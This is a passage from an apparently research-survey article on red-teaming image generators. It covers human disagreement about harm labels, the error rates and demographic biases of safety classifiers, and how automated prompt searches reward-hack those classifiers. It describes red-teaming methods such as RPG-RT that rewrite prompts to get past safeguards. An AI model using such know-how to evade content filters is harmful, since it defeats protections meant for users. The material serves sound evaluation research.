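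*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of a raised middle finger, which is offensive in the United States but harmless in some other cultures. Any single score a classifier gives to a picture of this gesture will be wrong for some viewers.

### What people found in Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt. For each prompt they saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each image. Anyone who spotted a harmful image could submit it and label the kind of harm and the group it targeted. In all, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

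Fourteen professional raters with safety training then checked the submissions, with five raters for each pair. An image counted as harmful unless at least three of the five called it safe. Seven proprietary image classifiers also scored every image, and the researchers counted an image as unsafe if any classifier gave a probability of harm above 50%.

People judged about 70% of the submitted images harmful. The classifiers missed 14% of the harmful images, or 9.9% of all the submitted images. Stable Diffusion's own filter missed 60% of the harmful images.

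The 14% is an average over a collection made up mostly of sexual images, which the classifiers handled very well. The last column below covers images that at least two raters placed in the category.

| Harm | Images submitted as this harm | Images where at least 3 of 5 raters saw it | Harmful images the classifiers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 769 | 4 of 795 |
| Violent | 322 | 214 | 100 of 243 |
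| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 | 13 of 17 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 4 | 7 of 10 |

The row for stereotypes stands out because participants reported that harm in 407 images, but a majority of raters saw it in only three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they recognize as a stereotype. The competition may also have encouraged doubtful submissions, because its leaderboard gave points for each rater who agreed and deducted none when nobody did. Nobody can distinguish between these explanations using a majority label, and anyone who treated that label as the truth would conclude that the competition had found almost no stereotypes.

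### One label, or a record of who disagrees

Suppose five people rate three images. All five call the first a violation, three call the second a violation, and only two, both members of the group depicted, call the third a violation. A majority vote would label the first two images as violations and the third as harmless. A record of the individual votes preserves the difference between 5–0 and 3–2, and if it includes the raters' backgrounds and reasons, it can also reveal a harm that one group sees and others miss.

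The Nibbler leaderboard kept part of this information. A participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, so a 3–2 split scored lower than a unanimous verdict. An automated search could use the same score as its reward, but it would still give little weight to an image that harms a small minority, since such an image would rarely earn more than 0.2. Avoiding this would require scoring each group's ratings separately and knowing which group each rater belongs to.

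Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected a record of this kind for *Whose View of Safety?*. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. They rated 1,000 Nibbler pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found each pair themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for harm to themselves than a White rater did was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. But small differences can still change verdicts. Of the 450 bias pairs, in simulations with five ratings per pair, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that everyone else would probably have passed. These pairs were chosen because earlier raters had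 disagreed about them, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary images.

Demographic group is also only a rough guide to someone's views. *PluriHarms* (2026), which studies how people rate the harmfulness of prompts, finds that traits affect ratings in combination. For instance, political differences in the ratings were larger among people with experience of online toxicity.

A larger panel averages out carelessness, like other random errors, but if raters have different values it only measures the split more precisely.

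### What agreement figures show

Published agreement figures for harmful images range from barely better than chance to almost perfect. One of the highest comes from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), in which two people labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Another comes from *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), in which experts on disability checked images against one guideline for people who are blind or have low vision and another for people with dwarfism. Each guideline lists six harms, such as putting blind people in blindfolds or depicting people with dwarfism as fantasy characters.

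| Study | Images | Labels | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 12,932 real and generated | Safe, unsafe, not applicable | 3 authors | 0.47 (Fleiss) |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues, nudity | Search results, high scores oversampled | None or weak, borderline, explicit | 3–4 from the author team | 0.46–0.57 (Fleiss) |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues, hate | 100 search results | Same three | 3 from the author team | 0.24 (Fleiss) |
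| Leng and colleagues | 400 generated, random sample | Safe, unsafe | 2 people | 0.786 (Cohen) |
| Xu and colleagues, blindness | 100 generated, random sample | Safe, unsafe, by written guideline | 3 experts | 0.65 (Cohen) |
| Xu and colleagues, dwarfism | 100 generated, random sample | Same | 3 experts | 0.97 (Cohen) |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 pairs chosen for disagreement | Five-point scale | 637 people | 0.24 (a related measure) |

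Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each label, while Fleiss' kappa pools all the annotators. The choice of images matters more than the choice between these two statistics. In the first section's example, 90% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.44 because 10% of the images were violations. If half had been violations, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The gap between the figures from Qu and colleagues and from Leng and colleagues is about as large.

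The studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. A random sample contains many easy images, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included many borderline ones. Qu and colleagues' annotators had a third option for images that were too blurred or confusing to judge, and 2,786 images were labeled that way. The table therefore doesn't show that people agree more about dwarfism than about nudity, but it does show that experts with a written guideline can agree closely about fairly subtle harms. Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators had no detailed rubric, which may partly explain their low agreement on hate.

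#### Why disagreement limits a classifier's apparent accuracy

A classifier can't match labels that contradict each other. Suppose two people each mark a share p of the images as violations, and their agreement is κ. If one person's labels are treated as a classifier's output and the other's as the truth, precision and recall are equal, and

$$F_1 = p+\kappa\,(1-p)$$

With a p of 10% and a kappa of 0.44, F1 is 0.50, so one careful person tested against another would look like a mediocre classifier.

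For hate on DALL·E 3, where 25 of 100 images were explicit violations, Kharlapenko and colleagues' judge had an F1 of 0.60. If two people each flagged a quarter of the images and agreed with a kappa of 0.24, their F1 against each other would be only about 0.43. The comparison is rough, because that kappa covers three labels and the judge's F1 is measured against the annotators' combined verdict, but it makes 0.60 look less poor. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute part of the judge's low precision on such harms to ambiguous labels.

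Combining labels from several people raises the limit on a classifier's measured accuracy but does not remove it. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain picture a violation. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it a violation only 65% of the time, so a classifier that always matched the majority of the public would still be marked wrong on about a third of such pictures.

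Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain every classifier error, however. If a classifier flags a painted wall that all the annotators called harmless, the classifier is wrong. Researchers who keep the individual votes can report accuracy on unanimous images separately, which shows how many errors are of this kind.

### Objections to relying on people

The obvious objection is the amount of work, and the earlier estimates, which assumed a content moderator's pace, were probably too low. Nibbler's raters spent just over five minutes on each pair because they also answered questions about the harm, its target and the prompt. If five raters each did the same for all 4,000 images in one White Circle search, the work would take about 1,700 hours in total. Rastogi and colleagues' raters took less than a minute per pair, but each received $22.50 for about 50 pairs. At that rate, collecting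 32 ratings for each of the 4,000 images would cost nearly $58,000.

People also have to look at the images. Qu and colleagues labeled all 12,932 themselves so that nobody else would have to. Xu and colleagues used experts to spare members of the two communities from seeing offensive pictures of people like themselves. This is considerate, but it means that the people whose judgment matters most are not the ones doing the labeling. (Two disability organizations did help to refine the guidelines.)

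Small groups of researchers don't represent the public either. In several of these studies, two or three people supplied the labels, often the authors themselves. Nibbler was open to anyone, but about 70% of its participants were from North America and Europe, judging by visits to its website. Nobody in Africa wrote prompts, and one participant submitted more than a third of the pairs. Quaye and colleagues expect that their 14 raters were much less diverse than the participants.

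Another reply is that red-teaming often tests whether a picture breaks a product's rules, which is a narrower question than whether it is harmful. Someone who sees nothing wrong with nudity can still tell that a picture breaks a rule against it. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose female nudity for their main comparison partly because all the products they tested prohibit it. In Nibbler, too, participants, raters and classifiers mostly agreed about sexual images. The argument from cultural difference is weak for a rule like this, although people can still disagree about borderline pictures.

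But somebody has to write the rules, and doing so requires value judgments. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 classified all 2,400 of Xu and colleagues' images as safe. The images came from prompts in which community members described how they wanted to appear in everyday life. The experts judged that 32.2% of the 1,200 images for blindness and low vision, and 37.5% of the 1,200 for dwarfism, broke the guidelines for those communities. Once the guidelines existed, the experts could apply them consistently, but a red team that relied on the two classifiers would not have known there was anything to look for.

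With a clear enough rubric, machines can also come close to an average human score. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 images, including diagrams and fake documents that could support harmful acts. It compared the average score of three vision-language judges with that of three people. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the scores differed by only 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. This is good evidence for using such judges on well-defined tasks. However, the rubrics covered how fully an image matched the request and served its harmful purpose, which is easier to agree on than whether a company should prohibit the image. Averaging the three people's scores also removes the disagreement that the Nibbler team wants to preserve.

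### Dividing the work between people and machines

Most researchers use people for part of the work. They can have people label a sample of images, then choose the classifier that best matches those labels. Leng and colleagues compared three classifiers with the labels people had agreed on for their 400 images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched 59.0% of the labels, the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%. They then used OpenAI's service to label 82,880 images, about 200 times as many as people had checked.

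This worked for Leng and colleagues partly because they had switched off the generators' external safeguards, so unsafe images were common. If only 1% of a product's images were violations, a random sample of 400 would contain about four, too few to measure recall. People would have to label more images, or oversample likely violations and correct for that afterwards.

People can instead review only the images that a classifier flags, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for nudity, but then they don't see the harmful images it misses. With Nibbler's seven classifiers, reviewers would never have seen 100 of the 243 harmful images in the violent category. Also checking a random sample of the unflagged images would give some idea of what the classifier misses. Quaye and colleagues recommend that people evaluate at least a subset of images. For developers who can't arrange this, they recommend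 using several classifiers and rechecking old results as classifiers improve.

Rastogi and colleagues also tried to imitate diverse raters with a small Gemma model, telling it to answer as a member of a demographic group. The correlation between the model's ratings and that group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still far too weak for the model to replace the human raters. A larger model might do better, but they did not test one.

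People can also write the starting prompts and let a machine expand them, as Quaye and colleagues did in *From Seed to Harvest*. This brings human experience into the choice of what to look for. But Quaye and colleagues used detectors to count the successes, so people were not the measure of harm.

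## How often the classifiers are wrong about generated images

False positives inflate the red-teaming success rate and false negatives lower it, so readers need both error rates to judge how far to trust a classifier. Many published accuracy figures combine the two.

### Web images and generated images

Most of the common detectors were trained on ordinary web images. Qu and colleagues built *UnsafeBench* partly to test how well such detectors work on generated images. They used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, and a large collection of web images. After they removed images that were too unclear to judge, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores.

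| Classifier | Harm | F1, web images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Multi-Headed Safety Classifier | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4V | Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

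The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier is the only detector in the table that did better on generated images, and the only one of the five trained on them. This fits the idea that detectors struggle with images unlike their training data. The drops for hate are much larger, but F1 also falls when violations are rarer, so some of the difference may come from the proportion of violating images.

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by content and noticed that many of the generated ones were in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real photographs that the detectors had correctly flagged, applied an oil-painting style at increasing strengths, and separately arranged the photographs in grids. After discarding cases where the content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations.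 NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally missed more of the variations as the style grew stronger or the grid finer.

All the originals were violations, so this experiment measures only false negatives. The sample of 17 photographs is also small. People may disagree about whether an oil painting of a nude breaks a rule that a photograph would break.

In the hate category, Qu and colleagues report that Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. They counted GPT-4V's refusals to answer as flags, which may explain part of its higher rate of wrong flags. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that about 16% of the images in the category were hateful, so precision was about 44% for Q16 and 28% for GPT-4V. A search guided by GPT-4V would find more of the hateful images, but nearly three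 quarters of the images it counted as successes would be harmless. Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images, including some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

These results are from 2024 and come from images made by older generators. Grids should matter less now, because newer generators produce more realistic images and a red-teaming loop normally scores one picture at a time. But later tests show that the classifiers are still unreliable on images from better generators.

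### High agreement can hide missed violations

Leng and colleagues chose OpenAI's moderation service because it agreed with human labels on 89.2% of images. But the agreement rate doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. The Stable Diffusion filter checks only for sexual content, and the same comparison also included prompts for violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, so the filter's low score probably came mostly from misses.

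A classifier can agree with human raters on around 90% of images and still have very low recall. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three moderation systems on 1,500 images from five downloadable generators. The generators made 250 of the images from ordinary news captions and the rest from prompts for five kinds of harm. Eight people rated the images, and each image received at least four ratings.

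The raters found sexual content in about 183 images. OpenAI's service flagged about 57 images as sexual, all but one of them correctly, and missed about 127. Its labels still matched the raters' on about 91% of the images, because most images had no sexual content. A program that never flagged anything would have matched on 88%.

The next table gives precision first and recall second, at a threshold of 0.5.

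| Harm | Share of images with it | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% | 10% / 20% |
| Violence | 34% | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% | 59% / 37% |
| Self-harm | 6% | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% | 9% / 59% |

OpenAI's service rarely flags harmless images but misses many harmful ones. Amazon's Rekognition catches far more of the sexual and self-harm images but also wrongly flags many more harmless ones. For self-harm, it wrongly flags about 290 images, a fifth of the harmless ones. Some of OpenAI's misses occur because Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mild content as a violation. OpenAI's 93% precision on self-harm is based on only about 15 flagged images, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%.

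A classifier with low recall can still provide a useful reward, because a search can use the score itself without a threshold. How well the classifier ranks images then matters more than its recall. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless image, where 0.5 is chance level. For self-harm, OpenAI's service had an AUC of 0.95 but flagged only 15% of the violations. Most violations evidently scored higher than most harmless images but stayed below the flagging threshold of 0.5. A search could still use those scores, but counting successes at that threshold would miss most of the violations it found.

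### The same image can be a violation under one policy only

Google's own tests of its classifier in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gave much better results. On about 500 synthetic images for each policy, the classifier had a precision of 88% and a recall of 90% for sexual content, and 80% and 90% for violence. Two other models, LlavaGuard and GPT-4o mini, found every violent image in the set, but only about 40% of the images they flagged were violations. Since 32% of the images were violations, both models must have wrongly flagged about 70% of the harmless ones, compared with about 10% for ShieldGemma 2.

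This comparison favors Google's model because the images were labeled under Google's policy, and the model learned from labels that Gemini produced under such policies. The policy prohibits gratuitous or shocking violence, but not all violence. When Google relabeled part of *UnsafeBench* in the same way, the number of violations fell sharply. Many images that Qu and colleagues had labeled unsafe were relabeled harmless, so flagging them now counted as an error.

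LlavaGuard's error rate also depended on its instructions. It wrongly flagged 87% of the harmless images in the relabeled violence set under its own policy, and 60% when Google gave it the policy behind the labels. Because the images and the model were the same both times, at least 27 percentage points of the original error rate came from the difference in policy. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gives a similar warning about comparing detectors with vision-language judges, whose results may differ only because they use different severity thresholds.

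Policy can't be the only explanation, though, because ShieldGemma's AUC for sexual content was 0.50 in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, no better than random. A classifier with a more lenient policy would have lower recall, but it should still score explicit images higher than news scenes. The two research groups probably ran the model differently, perhaps in how they worded the instructions or converted its answers into scores. Anyone who downloads a classifier to use as a reward should therefore test it in exactly the setup the search will use.

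### What happens on well-guarded products

The tests so far used downloadable generators or public collections. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested older detectors, with thresholds from earlier papers, on images that searches had produced from commercial products. The table shows their nudity results for NudeNet and InternVL2, an open vision-language model that some earlier searches used as a judge. The columns for harmless images are calculated from the published precision, recall and image counts.

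| Target | Violations / images | NudeNet, recall | NudeNet, harmless flagged | InternVL2, recall | InternVL2, harmless flagged | InternVL2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 / 258 | 0.55 | 8% | 0.83 | 40% | 0.70 |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 0.08 | 1% | 0.79 | 57% | 0.35 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 / 164 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.88 | 71% | 0.19 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 / 87 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.95 | 79% | 0.29 |
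| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 0.24 | 5% | 0.95 | 94% | 0.33 |

NudeNet and InternVL2 make opposite errors. NudeNet rarely flags a harmless image on these images, but it misses nearly half of the violations on Leonardo.ai and at least three quarters of them on every other product. InternVL2 finds most of the violations on every product, but it flagged about 61 of the 64 images from GPT-Image-2, so its reward there gives the prompt writer very little information.

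#### Rare violations lower precision

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of violations and 5% of harmless images. If p is the base rate, its precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

For 10,000 images, this gives the following results.

| Base rate | Violations flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
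| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Nearly all its flags are right on a permissive generator, but six out of seven are wrong on a well-guarded one because violations are rare there. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier could flag only about 0.2% of harmless images and still keep precision at 80%. In the Kharlapenko comparison, no detector that found most of the violations had a false positive rate nearly that low.

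Q16's results for self-injury show the same effect in real data. Its precision was 0.73 on Nano Banana 2 and 0.18 on DALL·E 3, mainly because 64 of the 100 Nano Banana 2 images were violations, compared with 19 of the 112 from DALL·E 3. The rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless images were much closer, at about 56% for Nano Banana 2 and 63% for DALL·E 3. Flagging every image in the Nano Banana 2 set would have given a precision of 0.64.

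#### The remaining images are harder

In the nudity table, InternVL2's precision fell from 0.70 on Leonardo.ai to 0.29 on Nano Banana 2, and the lower share of violations explains only part of that drop. If its error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have fallen to about 0.41. The rest of the fall came from the false positive rate, which roughly doubled from 40% to 79%.

A likely reason for NudeNet's low recall is that the product's own safeguards remove the images that are easiest to recognize. Suppose a generator would produce 80 obvious violations and 20 subtle ones, and a detector flags 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Its recall is 74%. If the product's filter blocks 70 of the obvious ones, 10 obvious and 20 subtle ones get through. The detector flags 11 of these 30, so its recall falls to 37% even though the detector hasn't changed. The base rate can't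 explain the low recall, because recall depends only on the violations.

Something similar may happen to the harmless images. A search for nudity on a well-guarded product yields many near misses, such as a suggestive pose with the body covered, which are harder to tell from violations than a landscape is. The labels count these borderline images as harmless, so a larger share of them would raise the false positive rate of any classifier that flags them. The calibrated judge, which has a written criterion for such cases, made far fewer of these errors than InternVL2.

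Stronger safeguards don't affect every detector equally. LAION's detector missed nearly all the violations on DALL·E 3 but found 77% of those on Nano Banana 2. The products' filters may remove different kinds of images. If so, a detector's recall on one product is a poor predictor of its recall on another.

All these figures are rough because the samples were small and not random. Differences between products may partly reflect how the researchers picked the images. NudeNet's recall of 0.05 on Nano Banana 2 means it found 1 of the 22 violations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Even the top of that range is far below its 55% recall on Leonardo.ai, so the drop is probably real.

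### False alarms about clothed people

NudeNet has a low false positive rate on commercial products, but not in other settings. Several recent papers test methods for stopping a generator from drawing nudity, and they find that many of the images NudeNet flags afterward contain no nudity.

*TEA* (2026) compared NudeNet with LlavaGuard on images that FLUX.1-dev produced from a standard set of adversarial prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. After the researchers altered the generator, NudeNet flagged 12.2% and LlavaGuard 0.3%. The paper shows examples of the flagged images from the altered generator. The people in them are clothed, and NudeNet had responded to skin on the upper chest, midriff or shoulders.

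If LlavaGuard had been right about every image, at least 83% of NudeNet's flags would have been false before the alteration and about 98% after it. LlavaGuard presumably misses some nudity, so the true shares may be lower. But the share of false flags should still rise as real nudity becomes rarer, as the base-rate calculation predicts. *TEA* still uses NudeNet for its main results, for comparability.

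*VisualErase* (2026) lists other things that NudeNet wrongly flags, including male torsos, blurred patches that look like censorship, armor, puppets and abstract textures that resemble skin. It reports NudeNet's results at a threshold of 0.45, which produces more of these false positives than a higher threshold would. For its main results, *VisualErase* instead counts only images with recognizable explicit anatomy. On a set of 83 images, this rule found 15 of 19 violations and flagged none of the 64 harmless images.

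The rule raised no false alarms in 64 images, which is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that the rule would work on a well-guarded product. The actual false positive rate could still be almost 5%. If it were, and only 1% of images were violations, about 85% of the flagged images would be harmless.

### Which people the classifiers wrongly flag

False alarms are also more common for some groups of people than for others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion filter and NSFW-CNN, a conventional image-recognition network that doesn't use CLIP. They used photographs that they treated as harmless, drawn from a collection of captioned web images and from MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. The table shows the share of photographs that each classifier wrongly flagged, by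 the perceived gender of the people in them.

| Classifier | Web photographs, women | Web photographs, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector was 28 times as likely to flag a web photograph of women as one of men. Most of the women that this detector and the other classifiers flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. LAION's detector raised one false alarm on 11,685 photographs without people, so a test on only landscapes and objects would have suggested that it almost never raised them.

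Leu and colleagues then covered random parts of the flagged pictures to see which parts affected the score. For LAION's detector, the most important area was usually the face, especially a woman's. In one photograph, the detector responded to a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. A search for nudity that used this detector as its reward could therefore be rewarded for harmless portraits of women but not for similar portraits of men.

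The Stable Diffusion filter made different mistakes, flagging sausages, bananas and donuts, apparently because of their shapes. That explanation is plausible because the filter was built only from sexual words.

The share of pictures flagged also varied with age. On the web photographs, LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people who looked between 15 and 29, 3.5% of those who looked between 30 and 64, and none of the older people. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged pictures of children under 15 most often, at a rate of 9.1%. Many of these pictures showed babies in diapers or without clothes. The filter's lower thresholds for images that resemble depictions of children may explain part of the difference. Those thresholds are a sensible precaution in a product, but a red-teaming count that uses the filter would include more harmless pictures of children than of adults.

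All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of web photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of those of darker-skinned people. This result is less certain because there were about eight times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people. Leu and colleagues also analyzed each trait separately, so a different mix of women and men in the two groups could account for some of the gap.

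The audit used real photographs, so the false-positive rates may differ for generated people. Leu and colleagues also did not measure false negatives, partly because collecting explicit images raises ethical problems. So NSFW-CNN's low false-positive rates may mean that it distinguishes nudity well, or only that it rarely flags anything.

### Violations that the classifiers miss

To measure how often classifiers miss violations, researchers need a large set of images known to be violations. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated about 36,000 such images for *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*. They studied what they call context shifts, in which the harmless parts of a scene change but the prohibited content remains. A reliable classifier should flag the image whatever surrounds the violation.

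The classifiers the study tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the images with nude or sexual content. Replacing NudeNet with a general vision-language model therefore doesn't eliminate missed violations, even for nudity, the harm that classifiers usually handle best. The study can't show how many false alarms each classifier would raise, because all the images were meant to be violations and a model that flagged every one would have had a perfect score.

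Detectors also miss violations in much simpler pictures. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on images chosen for their obvious nudity. The check covered 1,800 detected items in six categories and found accuracy between 68% and 73.3%, with both false positives and false negatives. On images from Stable Diffusion, which had simpler content, the detector still missed 11.9%.

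The miss rates that Xie and colleagues found vary enough to change a reported success rate considerably. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are violations and the classifier raises no false alarms. With a miss rate of 4.1%, the classifier would flag 9.6% of the images, but with a miss rate of 36% it would flag only 6.4%. Two teams testing the same generator with the same prompts could therefore get different results, with one reporting a success rate a third lower than the other's.

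## Whether the search learns to trigger the classifier without causing harm

A classifier's error rates depend on the images it scores, and in an automated search its scores influence which images come next. A classifier that makes few mistakes on the first thousand images can make many on the next thousand, once the prompt writer starts imitating prompts whose images were wrongly flagged. Reward hacking can arise this way without the prompt writer planning it, because the search imitates whichever prompts scored well.

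### Why selection magnifies errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose a prompt writer produces 1,000 prompts and the target model generates one image from each. Ten of the images are violations, and the classifier flags 7 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless images. So about 57 images are rewarded, and about 12% of those are violations.

In the second round, the prompt writer produces another 1,000 prompts by imitating the 57 successful ones equally often. A wall of red paint is easy to draw again, but the product's safeguards block many attempts to repeat a violation. Say that the harmless pattern repeats 80% of the time and earns another flag, while the real one repeats only 20% of the time. The measured success rate is then

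$$\frac{50\times0.8+7\times0.2}{57}=\frac{41.4}{57}\approx 73\%$$

but violations make up only 1.4/41.4, or 3%, of the flagged images. The table adds a third round with the same repeat rates.

| Round | Images flagged, out of 1,000 | Violations among them | Violations as a share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 7 | 12% |
| 2 | 726 | 25 | 3% |
| 3 | 780 | 7 | 1% |

The second round finds more violations than the first, so some of the early progress is real. By the third round, images of painted walls have replaced most of these violations.

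The outcome depends on which pattern repeats more reliably. If the two rates were swapped, violations would rise from 12% to 36% of flagged images in the second round, so selection would reduce the share of false positives. Only experiments can show which outcome occurs in practice.

A team that used one classifier for both the search and the evaluation would see its success rate climb from 5.7% to 73% and then 78%, with no sign of a problem. If the team corrected the second-round rate with a precision measured in the first round, the result would still be too high. It would be 73% × 12%, or about 9%, when only 2.5% of the prompts had produced a flagged violation. The human labels used to correct a success rate have to come from the same stage of the search.

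Selection inflates scores even when a classifier's errors are pure noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which the score s is the true value h plus independent noise that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution and μ is the average true value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

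If random errors in the classifier's scores vary as much as the harm does, an image that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point above the mean in harm, though a higher score still indicates more harm. *FLIRT* tested random errors by flipping labels, so its test could not reveal the painted-wall problem, in which raising the score steers the search away from violations.

### Rescoring three methods

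Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this problem in three existing red-teaming methods. They ran each method with its original kind of reward, then rescored the resulting images with their calibrated judge.

Curiosity-driven red teaming is a reinforcement-learning method from Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues. In this test, its reward came from FalconsAI, a not-safe-for-work detector. The second method imitated FGPI, which trains a prompt writer on feedback about earlier images.

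The third, RPG-RT, comes from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrites each starting prompt 30 times, and a detector checks the images the target model returns. Rewrites that produce flagged images rank above those that lead to a refusal or an unflagged image. A separate scoring model makes finer distinctions based on how harmful an image seems and how closely it matches what the original prompt would have produced on an unprotected generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the language model to make preferred rewrites more likely than rejected ones. By default, the cycle runs ten times.

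RPG-RT's scoring model learns to recognize harm by comparing images the detector flagged with images it passed. The same detector is used to calculate the final success rate. If it flags bare shoulders as nudity, the error affects the ranking and the scoring model, and the image is then counted as a success.

| Method | Target | Success by its own classifier | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
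| Curiosity-driven | FLUX.2 with a permissive filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style | FLUX.2 with a permissive filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 calls (0.3%) |

All three methods scored well on their own measure and poorly on the judge's, but the rows use different denominators. The FGPI-style row counts prompts in both columns, and each prompt had several chances to succeed because it was rewritten five times. Counted by image, the judge's figure for that row is 2.9%.

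The RPG-RT row compares a percentage of prompts (52%) with the judge's percentage of images. Each of the 33 prompts had 30 attempts, for a total of 990 calls to DALL·E 3. The 3 successful images came from at most 3 prompts, so the judge's figure would be between 3% and 9% of prompts. Measured by prompt, the success rate falls from 52% to at most 9%, which is still a large drop.

#### Ordinary mistakes or learned ones

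RPG-RT's 52% doesn't prove that the search learned to exploit NudeNet. If a prompt succeeds when NudeNet flags any of its 30 images, and the errors are independent, a false positive rate of 2.4% per image is enough to produce it:

$$1-0.976^{30}\approx 52\%$$

On the same researchers' labeled DALL·E 3 images, NudeNet flagged about 2 of the 136 harmless ones, or 1.5%. At that rate, false positives alone would make about 36% of the prompts count as successful. Much of the 52% could therefore come from false positives and a generous way of counting successes.

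The 100% for Curiosity-driven red teaming is harder to dismiss. Either FalconsAI flags nearly everything this generator draws, or the search found a kind of picture that FalconsAI always wrongly flags. Such a prompt writer tends to repeat a few prompts that work, so a single reliable false positive would be enough to produce 100%. FalconsAI's flag rate on images from the prompt writer before training would help decide between the two explanations, but the comparison covers only the trained systems.

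Some of each gap may also come from different definitions. The calibrated judge checked for explicit female nudity, whereas Cao and colleagues also count exposed male genitals and buttocks. An image can therefore meet their definition but not the judge's, even if no classifier makes a mistake.

The violations the judge missed explain little of RPG-RT's low count. The judge detected about 70% of the violations in labeled DALL·E 3 images, so if it flagged 3 of RPG-RT's images, the actual number of violations might be 4 or 5.

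Other methods failed on DALL·E 3 without any reward hacking. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three older methods (SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt) on downloadable generators, the success rates were 92% to 100%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% by both their own classifiers and human review.

### Swapping the reward

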